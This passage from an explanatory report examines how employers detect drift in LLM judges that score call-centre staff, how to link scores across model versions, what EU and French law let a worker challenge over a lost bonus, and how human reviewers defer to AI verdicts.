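Examination boards have long faced this problem with human markers. They address it with trend scoring, which means marking the same set of answers again in each marking period. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends the same method for language models. An employer could store 400 calls, have people grade them, and have the judge score them after every change to the model, rubric or instructions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that the stored items and their human grades never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically move its scores on them.

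Suppose that an update raises the number of failures on those 400 calls from 32 to 48.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 346 | 22 | 368 |
| Old version failed | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

If the update had made the judge neither harsher nor more lenient, the 28 calls with changed verdicts should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

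(22 − 6)² / (22 + 6) = 256/28 = 9.1

Luck alone would produce a value this large less than one time in 200, so the judge has almost certainly become harsher. With 100 calls and the same proportions, the value would be only 2.3, and luck alone would produce a value larger than that about one time in eight. The employer should choose the stored calls without regard to their old grades. If it kept only calls that had passed, noise could produce new failures but no new passes.

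Numerical scores carry more information than passes and fails, so fewer pieces of work may need regrading to detect drift. Regrading 20 essays detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the fifth, the 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

Testing many questions, or testing repeatedly, produces false alarms. An employer that tests 50 rubric questions separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three even if nothing has changed. Li found that the common method of repeating the test whenever a new result arrives raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative allows for continuous checking, and it detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs.

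If the stored calls keep their grades while the live average falls, the employer should listen to recent calls to find out whether the callers, the products or the staff have changed. The stored set also needs new calls as the business changes. For a while, the same version of the grader should grade both the old set and its replacement so that the employer can compare them.

### What four points can cost

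The update in the example raises the failure rate from 8 to 12 per cent. Suppose a handler takes 200 calls a month, fails at those average rates, and gets a bonus whenever at least 90 per cent of the calls pass. Allowing for chance variation, the handler would have about an 88 per cent chance of a bonus each month under the old version and about a 23 per cent chance under the new one. The handler would go from ten or eleven bonuses a year to about three for the same work.

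Lowering the threshold from 90 to 86 per cent would roughly restore the old standard. Educational testing has more general rules for converting scores between scales. The simplest adds the difference between the two averages on the stored work. Linear linking also allows for a change in how widely the scores spread:

score on old scale = μₒ + (σₒ/σₙ)(x − μₙ)

Here x is the new score, μₒ and μₙ are the old and new versions' average scores on the stored calls, and σₒ and σₙ are the standard deviations of those scores. If the old version averaged 82 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new one averages 78 with a standard deviation of 12, a new score of 90 becomes 92 and a new score of 60 becomes 67. Adding the four-point difference in averages to every score would give 94 and 64.

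A third method, equipercentile linking, matches scores by rank, so a score at the new version's 70th percentile is converted to the score at the old version's 70th percentile. It is more flexible but needs more data. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays to adjust the judges' scores to match human ones, linear linking reduced the typical error from 191 points to 154, while equipercentile linking reduced it only to 178.

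Adding a constant to a model's scores worked well for averages. It removed almost all of the false 133-point decline between versions of Sonnet, though a constant estimated from 100 essays would typically be off by about seven points. It worked less well for individual scores, as the results for one harsh model at a pass mark of 600 show. The model wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays, and the correction reduced this to 10 per cent but raised false passes from 1 per cent to 16 per cent.

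### When conversion cannot work

Zhang and Yang use a simple model to show which changes a conversion can repair:

s = h(w·z + b)

In this model, z describes the qualities of a piece of work, w is the weight the judge gives each quality, b is the judge's leniency, and h turns the total into a score. If only b changes, all scores move in the same direction and the ranking stays the same, so old scores can be converted to new ones.

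If the weights w change, people's rankings can change too. Suppose one handler scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and another scores 6 and 9. With equal weights the second leads by 15 to 14, but if accuracy counts double, the first leads by 23 to 21. The new totals can't in general be calculated from the old ones, because calls with the same old total can have different new totals, so the employer has to regrade the calls. Staff may also change how they work, since different qualities now earn points.

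If h becomes almost flat, as with Mistral Small on research proposals, nearly everyone gets the same score, so the employer shouldn't use the new version for that task.

Ranking people separately under each version of a grader removes the need to convert scores between versions. When Guo had each version of Opus accept its top 30 per cent of papers, the two versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when the decisions were based on their ratings. But this kind of rule fails the same share of people however good the group is.

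All these remedies depend on knowing which judge produced each score. Microsoft's *Quality Evaluation Agent evaluation criteria versioning* (2026) describes call-centre software that saves every edit to the criteria as a new version. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades a retailer's chatbots and records the model version and configuration with each result, and employers should keep records at least as good for employees' scores.

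### Is a better judge still unfair?

The human grades on the stored calls show whether an update has made the judge more accurate. If people agree with 18 of the 22 new failures and 5 of the 6 new passes, the update has corrected 23 verdicts and made 5 wrong, which is a good reason to adopt it.

Comparing people across the change is still unfair, even if the later scores are more accurate. If one handler left in June with an average of 92 and an equally good colleague started in July and averages 88, the four-point difference comes from the change in the judge.

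Staff aren't entitled to future false passes, but keeping a bonus threshold based on the old scores makes the bonus harder to earn. Suppose neither version of the grader fails a good call, but the old one caught two-thirds of real failures and the new one catches them all. A limit of 10 per cent recorded failures used to allow 15 per cent real failures, and now allows only 10 per cent. The employer has made the standard much stricter, perhaps without noticing. It may want the stricter standard, but it should choose it openly and tell staff before it takes effect.

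Switching to a better AI grader may also affect workers unequally. Zhang and Yang compared six open models on the same proposals, and Gemma 4 matched expert reviewers' ratings best. It scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than its predecessor, Gemma 3, did. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score could not offset both the drop for weaker workers and the rise for stronger ones.

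The fairest way for the employer to compare people is to regrade everyone's calls from the whole period with the new version. If the recordings no longer exist, it can compare people only on months graded by the same version. The employer can avoid much of this problem by changing versions between bonus periods, if the supplier keeps the old version available until then.

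## What European law lets a worker challenge

Suppose a call handler in Lyon misses a monthly bonus of €300 because an LLM judge gave her calls an average score of 78 and the bonus requires at least 80. Her manager approved the month's bonus list without reviewing any of the calls. She may want to be told that software scored her, to learn why the score was low, to have a person review the calls, and to get the €300. How much of this she can obtain depends on contestability, a worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for a score, challenge it and have it corrected.

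Three EU laws bear on what a worker can challenge. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI mainly as a product and puts duties on the companies that supply and use it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through apps such as Uber.

| Right | AI Act | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, about the use of personal data | Yes |
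| To an explanation | Yes, for serious decisions, but the start date is unclear | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes |
| To human review | No | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes |
| To have the decision changed | No | Only a right to contest it | Yes, if it infringed the worker's rights |

The AI Act also lets anyone complain to a public authority. The Lyon handler is an ordinary employee, so the directive doesn't cover her. Her claim to a review depends on the GDPR, and her claim to the money mostly on French employment law.

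### When a grader counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's protection for workers applies only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 4, on employment, includes software intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An LLM judge that scores calls or CVs clearly fits this description.

Code review is harder to classify because the classification depends on the system's purpose. A tool that comments on proposed changes evaluates code, but it also evaluates programmers if the employer starts counting its rejections in appraisals. BDA's *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from Germany's employers' federation, warns that an employer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including a quality management system. The guide also treats a personnel department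 that uses Google's Gemini to compare and pre-sort CVs as a high-risk user. An employer that pastes its own rubric into a general chatbot may therefore have more duties than one that buys a specialised product.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk. BDA gives an example of each of the four exempt kinds: software that spots duplicate applications, improves the wording of a finished document, checks whether a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern, or translates documents before someone assesses them. A supplier of call-scoring software might argue that its scores also only prepare for a manager's assessment.

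That argument should fail because, as Schöbel (2026) notes in *Die KI-VO im Omnibus*, the exemption never covers profiling. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, and a dashboard that shows each call handler's average score is hard to describe as anything else.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and must register an exempt system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, which critics said would make it harder for outsiders and regulators to check exemptions, according to Schöbel. The final law keeps the requirement, so outsiders will be able to see which exemption a provider claims, but the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database.

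### What suppliers and employers will owe

Articles 13 to 15 require the provider to give the employer instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The provider must also design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to let a person understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule it.

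These instructions would give the employer several details that a sales claim of "over 90%" omits, but these articles give workers no right to see the instructions. A provider's figures may also not hold for questions that the employer wrote. Article 15 does not require a rubric to capture good work. A judge that applies its rubric correctly could therefore be accurate in the Act's sense even if the rubric fails every handler who stays silent while a widow cries.

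Article 26 requires employers to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and make sure that the data they enter is relevant and sufficiently representative. Before using the system, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives about it. They must also tell anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions, including job applicants.

Article 26(2) also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the article requires only this assignment. The Lyon firm could therefore argue that it complied by naming a well-trained manager, even though the manager approved the scores without reading them.

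Workers may also lack the records they need to challenge a score. Employers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a firm pays an annual bonus in January, a handler who wants to dispute a score from the previous March may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the log.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of AI systems to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private call centre or software company is normally exempt, but may still have to carry out an impact assessment under the GDPR, which concerns risks from the use of personal data.

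### A delay to December 2027, or longer

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

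| Date | What begins to apply to employers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring workers' emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, except parts with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for systems on the Annex III list, including Articles 6, 13 to 15, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

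The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Employers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who operate AI understood it sufficiently. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that European trade unions denounced the change. BDA tells its members that they can regard the duty as an appeal to employers, since the Act sets no penalty for breaching it, though an employer that ignores it may be liable for any resulting damage. The change matters for grading because a manager who doesn't know how often an LLM judge is wrong has little reason to question it.

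For many workers the delay will last beyond December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, that selling one unit before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the Lyon firm's supplier sold its first copy in 2026 and never changed the design, an employer could buy another copy in 2029 and still have none of the high-risk duties.

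Language models change so often that the exemption may not last long. The provider may withdraw the old model, and its replacement can grade very differently. Such a change would seem to be significant. But the original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first formal check of the system. Systems sold before the deadline never needed that check. A supplier could also argue that it replaced a component and did not change the design.

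Article 85 already lets anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but it has no duty to rule on the handler's €300. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) doubt whether such a complaint should be called a remedy. The high-risk duties also don't apply to employers until December 2027, so until then a complaint about worker scoring would have to concern something else, such as the ban on emotion recognition.

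The handler may not know where to complain, either. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the privacy think tank FPF, lists eight countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point by summer 2026, three of them provisionally. France was not among them. If the supplier built both the language model and the grading system, the Commission's AI Office supervises the supplier, while the national authority still supervises the employer.

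### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. Parliament added it late in the negotiations, at least indirectly in response to an earlier report by Wendehorst.

The right applies only if the employer has made a decision, so a refused bonus counts, but a score that nobody has acted on probably doesn't. The employer must also have made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. A recital narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner think the phrase covers any use that could materially influence the result. The Lyon firm's decision meets either test, because the score determined it.

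The system must also be a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Legal writers disagree about whether the Article 6(3) exemption removes the right. If it does, an employer could avoid the right by claiming that it used the scores only for preparation. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest a sensible compromise: workers lose the right if the provider's system as a whole is exempt, but an employer that uses a high-risk system can't exempt itself by describing its own use as minor.

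The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. A decision has legal effects if it creates, removes or changes a legal position, so refusing a bonus that the contract promises should qualify. Losing a discretionary bonus would have to affect the worker about as seriously as a legal effect would, and she would have to consider that the loss harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view counts under this wording, but it would help her to name a right, such as protection from discrimination.

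*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the GDPR entitles the handler to an explanation because software alone made the decision, Article 86 adds little. It is most useful to a worker whose manager considered the score before following it.

A useful explanation for the handler in Lyon might be that the judge failed her on the condolences question in half of her calls, that this lowered her score by 2.5 points, and that the manager approved the result without checking any of those calls. A statement that "AI supported a holistic assessment" would give her nothing to dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 argument that even an accurate account of what led to a decision is not a meaningful explanation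 if the person can't use it to contest or correct the result.

The employer may not have the information to explain a score. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information passes from a language model's maker to the software supplier, the personnel department and then the applicant, and warns of gaps along the way. The employer can at least disclose its own rubric, the weights and the transcript, which a handler would probably find more useful than a description of the model.

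### Does that right already apply?

Before the amendment, Stanciu (2025), a lawyer at the firm Noerr, said in the talk *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment didn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

On one reading, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since August. The legislators postponed three named sections of Chapter III but, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), left the general application date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Their reasons for the delay don't fit Article 86 well, since an employer hardly needs a technical standard to explain why it refused a bonus. Annex III, which lists the systems concerned, is also outside the three sections.

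The other reading is that the right can't operate until December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved has also been postponed, so many wouldn't know to ask. Schöbel groups Article 86 with the duties of those who use high-risk systems but doesn't discuss this question.

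Article 111(2) seems to me to favour the second reading. It applies "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if they change significantly on or after that date. The exception for private employers' systems is the list of banned practices. Every system in use today went into use before the new date, so the rule, taken literally, would keep Article 86 from binding the Lyon firm now, and perhaps for years after 2027. A worker's lawyer could reply that the recital presents the grace period as relief from redesign and certification, and that an explanation requires neither.

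Employers' guides give little help. BDA lists employers' duties for high-risk systems but doesn't mention explanations, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog's guide to the Act's dates, doesn't discuss Article 86. Until a court settles the matter, a worker who wants an explanation should also ask under the GDPR.

### Decisions that nobody really made

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. A call handler's scores and the AI judge's written justifications are very likely personal data too, so the handler can ask for them now, whether or not a manager was involved. The employer normally has a month to reply and must leave out or mask details whose disclosure would harm other people's rights,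 such as a client's private information.

Article 22 goes further but covers fewer decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent, the worker can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

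*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the word "solely" excludes many decisions. But a decision can still count as solely automated if a person signs it. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and actually considers the relevant data. The Lyon manager approved the bonus list without opening a call, so the handler has a good case that software alone decided.

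In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to work. It found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The Lyon handler would need similar evidence, such as a record showing that her manager approved 40 people's bonuses in three minutes. Her case would be much weaker if the manager had opened a few of her calls and agreed with the AI judge, even if the manager had simply trusted the score.

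The Court of Justice widened Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman might have got no explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

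Hiring can work in the same way. If an assessment company scores applicants and sells the results to employers who reject nearly everyone below 60, the company itself may be making automated decisions. The Lyon case fits less easily, because the employer controls both the scoring and the bonus. The handler could argue that her manager drew strongly on the score, but she doesn't face the gap in protection that worried the Court, since she knows whom to ask.

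In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

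This would suit an LLM judge. Nobody can give a call handler a readable account of the billions of numbers inside a language model, but the employer can tell her that she would have averaged 80.5 and got the bonus if the judge had passed her on condolences in every call. The employer can't refuse to explain a score merely by calling the method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the worker's right. But both judgments are about credit, and the Court hasn't yet applied them to a score at work.

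A pending change to Article 22, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 separately from the AI Act amendment, would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present an employer would struggle to show that it needs software to decide a bonus, because a manager could decide it after listening to some calls. The proposal would remove that objection but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The Lyon handler's dispute would then shift from whether the firm may automate her bonus to how well it handles her challenge.

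### Emotions in a voice and in a transcript

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. BDA explains that the ban covers feelings such as anger and satisfaction but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. The ban has no grace period for older systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but in practice a country can't impose fines until it has set up its authority.

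The article doesn't specify how the system must infer the emotion, but the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" has the same limit. In the guidelines' examples, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover analysing the sentiment of written text, because the text is not biometric data.

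Software that infers from a call handler's pitch that she was angry breaks the ban on inferring emotions. An LLM judge that infers the same from a transcript of her words alone probably doesn't, because the transcript is text, even though it came from her voice. Checking whether she said sorry doesn't involve inferring an emotion. A transcript that labels sighs and raised voices is harder to classify, because some software had to analyse the voice to add the labels.

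The distinction makes little sense from the worker's side. Where sentiment scores affect pay, a handler would lose the same amount whether the software misread her tone or her words. Voice analysis may be more intrusive, because people control their tone less easily, but that seems a weak reason to leave out analysis of words. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still apply the article's broader wording.

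The guidelines also allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions, for example to help staff deal with angry callers. A firm could then grade handlers by how angry their callers sounded, which would penalise handlers who take calls about disputed estates. The guidelines' example doesn't settle whether such grading is lawful. The guidelines also allow a firm to read employees' emotions for training, but only if the results aren't shared with the personnel department and can't affect appraisals or promotion.

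### Platform workers and everyone else

The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from a voice or a transcript. It covers employees and self-employed people who work through a digital platform that organises their work with automated systems. It could cover someone who takes calls at home through an app that assigns and rates each call, but it would not cover the Lyon handler, who works for an ordinary call centre.

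It also gives workers much stronger rights to challenge a decision. These rights apply to decisions that an automated system makes "or supports", so a platform can't avoid them by adding a manager's signature. The worker can get an explanation from a person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

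EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't normally create duties for a private company by itself, so platform workers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for a national law.

The European Parliament wants similar rules for all workers. In December 2025 it asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Its suggestions included a right to an explanation, human oversight and a ban on processing data about workers' emotions. The Commission had just begun consulting unions and employers on algorithmic management and other topics for a planned Quality Jobs Act. Parliament's request does not oblige the Commission to propose these rules, and it gives the Lyon handler no rights.

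### The lost bonus under French law

The AI Act lets countries keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, and French employment law gives the handler some protections that the EU laws leave out. Under French law, an employer must tell employees about its evaluation methods before using them, and the methods must be relevant to their purpose. This relevance requirement comes closer to requiring validity than anything in Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act. The handler could argue that counting condolences is not relevant to measuring how well she helps bereaved people.

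The firm must also consult its works council, the elected body that represents employees, before it introduces technology to monitor them. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, says employers may not record staff calls permanently or systematically unless a law requires it. Scoring every call normally requires recording every call, so the CNIL could object to the whole scheme even if each score were correct.

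The handler would claim the €300 at an employment tribunal. French courts require bonus targets to be realistic and known to the employee at the start of the period, and expect the employer to produce the figures it used. If the supplier changed the model mid-month and the new version graded more harshly, she could argue that the firm had changed the target without telling her. The tribunal can order the firm to pay whether or not the decision was "solely" automated. French law also bans financial penalties, so the firm can't withhold a bonus to punish misconduct, but it can refuse one if she missed a valid target.

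The worker should probably start with a GDPR request for the scores, transcripts and justifications, and ask in the same letter for a person to review the decision. These records may show that the score was right. If they show that the AI grader misapplied the rubric, she has evidence for the review and for the tribunal. If the grader applied a poor rubric correctly, a reviewer who uses the same rubric will probably confirm the score, and she will have to challenge the rubric itself.

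The AI Act doesn't govern how a local employer scores its staff in Britain, where the Co-op's handlers work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make most decisions that significantly affect a worker without "meaningful human involvement", but the employer must tell the worker about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

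## Whether human review corrects wrong scores

A human reviewer may not notice or correct an AI grader's mistakes, though the rules on human intervention assume they will. The reviewer may see only the score or a summary of the work, misunderstand the criterion, or have too little time to check it or too little authority to overrule the grader. They may also read the grader's verdict first and find it convincing.

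Employers also rely on human review to correct wrong scores. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### Call handlers who can challenge a score

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025, and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In the survey, 81.3 per cent of call handlers worked under constant voice recording, which typically comes with sentiment analysis. The share whose calls are also scored may be lower.

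Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the sentiment software was introduced. Developers and managers usually told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the union representatives doubted this and suspected that the software might penalise accents or neurodiverse employees.

Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the software worked. Such a manager can still listen to a call and decide whether the handler was rude, but can't tell whether a six-point drop in a handler's average was caused by the handler's work, a new model or a bad transcript.

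In some of the call centres, handlers can ask a manager to review a call that got a negative score, but in others a review is hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge its scores more easily and a manager could correct them.

This evidence is about perceptions and doesn't show that the reviewed scores were more accurate. Firms that let staff challenge scores may also treat them better in other ways. And a manager who listens sympathetically might improve people's feelings even while confirming every score.

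### Reviewers who follow the software, and reviewers who don't

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They asked 528 online participants to choose three of five applicants to interview and gave them four minutes to read all five CVs. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose preferences the researchers controlled. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

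| Simulated AI | Share of its recommendations favouring White applicants | Chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, people reproduced it almost exactly. When it was extreme, they resisted a little.

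The four main applicants were equally good, so participants who followed the AI never picked a worse person. That makes the participants look less careless, but it also makes the bias harder for reviewers to catch. No single shortlist contained a visible mistake, and the bias appeared only when the researchers combined more than 1,500 shortlists. A recruiter who carefully checked every rejection one at a time could still miss it.

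Participants who said the AI's recommendations weren't important were only partly protected from its bias. They hardly changed their choices when it strongly favoured the groups that stereotypes associate with a job, but their choices shifted by 49 per cent on average when its bias went against the stereotype. They may have noticed only the kind of bias they had heard of. A manager may likewise watch for sexism in an LLM judge but never think to check whether it marks down answers that use a regional phrase.

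The participants weren't necessarily recruiters, and they saw recommendations, not scores. Professionals behaved differently but did no better in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased.

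The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) says the same professionals largely ignored the AI and decided in line with their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. The two descriptions are consistent if each decision was between two options, because a person who ignored the advice completely would still match it half the time. These reviewers were independent enough to overrule the software, but they replaced its bias with their own. An employer therefore can't treat frequent overruling as proof that its reviewers are correcting mistakes.

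### Which mistakes people notice

Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Each person saw the original table and the AI's figure, and was asked whether the figure was correct.

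Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77 per cent of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules about which figures count, although those rules were on the screen. Misunderstanding also affected how they judged a correct figure. Only 21 per cent accepted it, because seeing why it was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

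A supervisor reviewing a probate call would probably notice that the AI grader had missed the call handler asking "could I take your date of birth?", but could easily overlook that it had passed a wrong explanation of inheritance tax, or could fail a correct one. The reviewer needs to know the subject at least as well as the call handler does.

Beck and colleagues made it harder for half of the participants to overrule the AI by requiring them to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those people rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections, and their overall accuracy was no worse. An employer that asks managers to justify overruling the AI grader, but not confirming its score, should expect fewer appeals to succeed, including deserved ones. Requiring a reason for either decision would be fairer.

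A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but it was only 75 pence. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, which is a reason not to let the manager who championed the software decide appeals.

Reviewers have limited time. A manager with 15 call handlers who each take 200 calls a month, at 20 minutes a call, would need 1,000 hours a month to listen to them all. Reviewers may also become less attentive as the software improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Similarly, a manager who has confirmed 50 sound scores in a row may listen less closely to the next call.

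### Seeing the verdict first

The judge's answer may influence even a reviewer with time and knowledge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 people who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Groups that worked unaided chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. Groups that saw GPT-4's labels before deciding chose 81 to 87 per cent of them, whether or not the screen said the suggestions came from an AI. They also found 19 excerpts in which someone said they based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 4 for the unaided groups.

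Seeing the labels didn't save time, but it made people more confident in their answers. A manager who feels sure of a score after reading the judge's reasons may therefore be no more reliable than one who feels less sure.

The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. It scored 0.47 when compared with the labels of the unaided groups, and 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen its answers. An employer would overrate its AI grader in the same way if it treated every score its managers left unchanged as correct.

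Some of the changes may have been improvements, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. The participants were paid online workers, and specialists might resist suggestions more. But it is hard to tell afterward whether the judge's verdict made a reviewer's grade more or less accurate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that someone relied too heavily on an AI. An employer can avoid this problem by having the reviewer grade the work before seeing the judge's verdict.

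A blind reviewer can still be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *More than a Judge*, describe earlier work in which six experts and an AI system graded reports by freelance software testers. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, but the AI agreed well with their average. Its weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more, were 0.70 to 0.82 for writing quality and 0.89 to 0.97 for how much of the software the tests covered. An expert who disagreed with that AI might well have been the one who was mistaken. On questions of judgement, two people who grade separately are a much better check than one.

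### What appeal figures can hide

An employer can count how often workers appeal their scores and how often they win, but both figures are easy to misread. Pannini and Benassi report neither for the call centres they studied.

In the earlier example of 1,000 identity checks, the judge wrongly failed 90 calls and wrongly passed 40. Suppose that handlers appeal ten of the fails, nine of which were wrong, and that six appeals succeed. The firm could truthfully say that staff had challenged only 1 per cent of scores. The table compares this with a firm where handlers appeal every false fail and always win.

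| | No appeals | Ten appeals, six successful | Every false fail corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fails | 90 | 84 | 0 |
| False passes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87.6% | 96% |
| Recorded pass rate (true rate 90%) | 85% | 85.6% | 94% |

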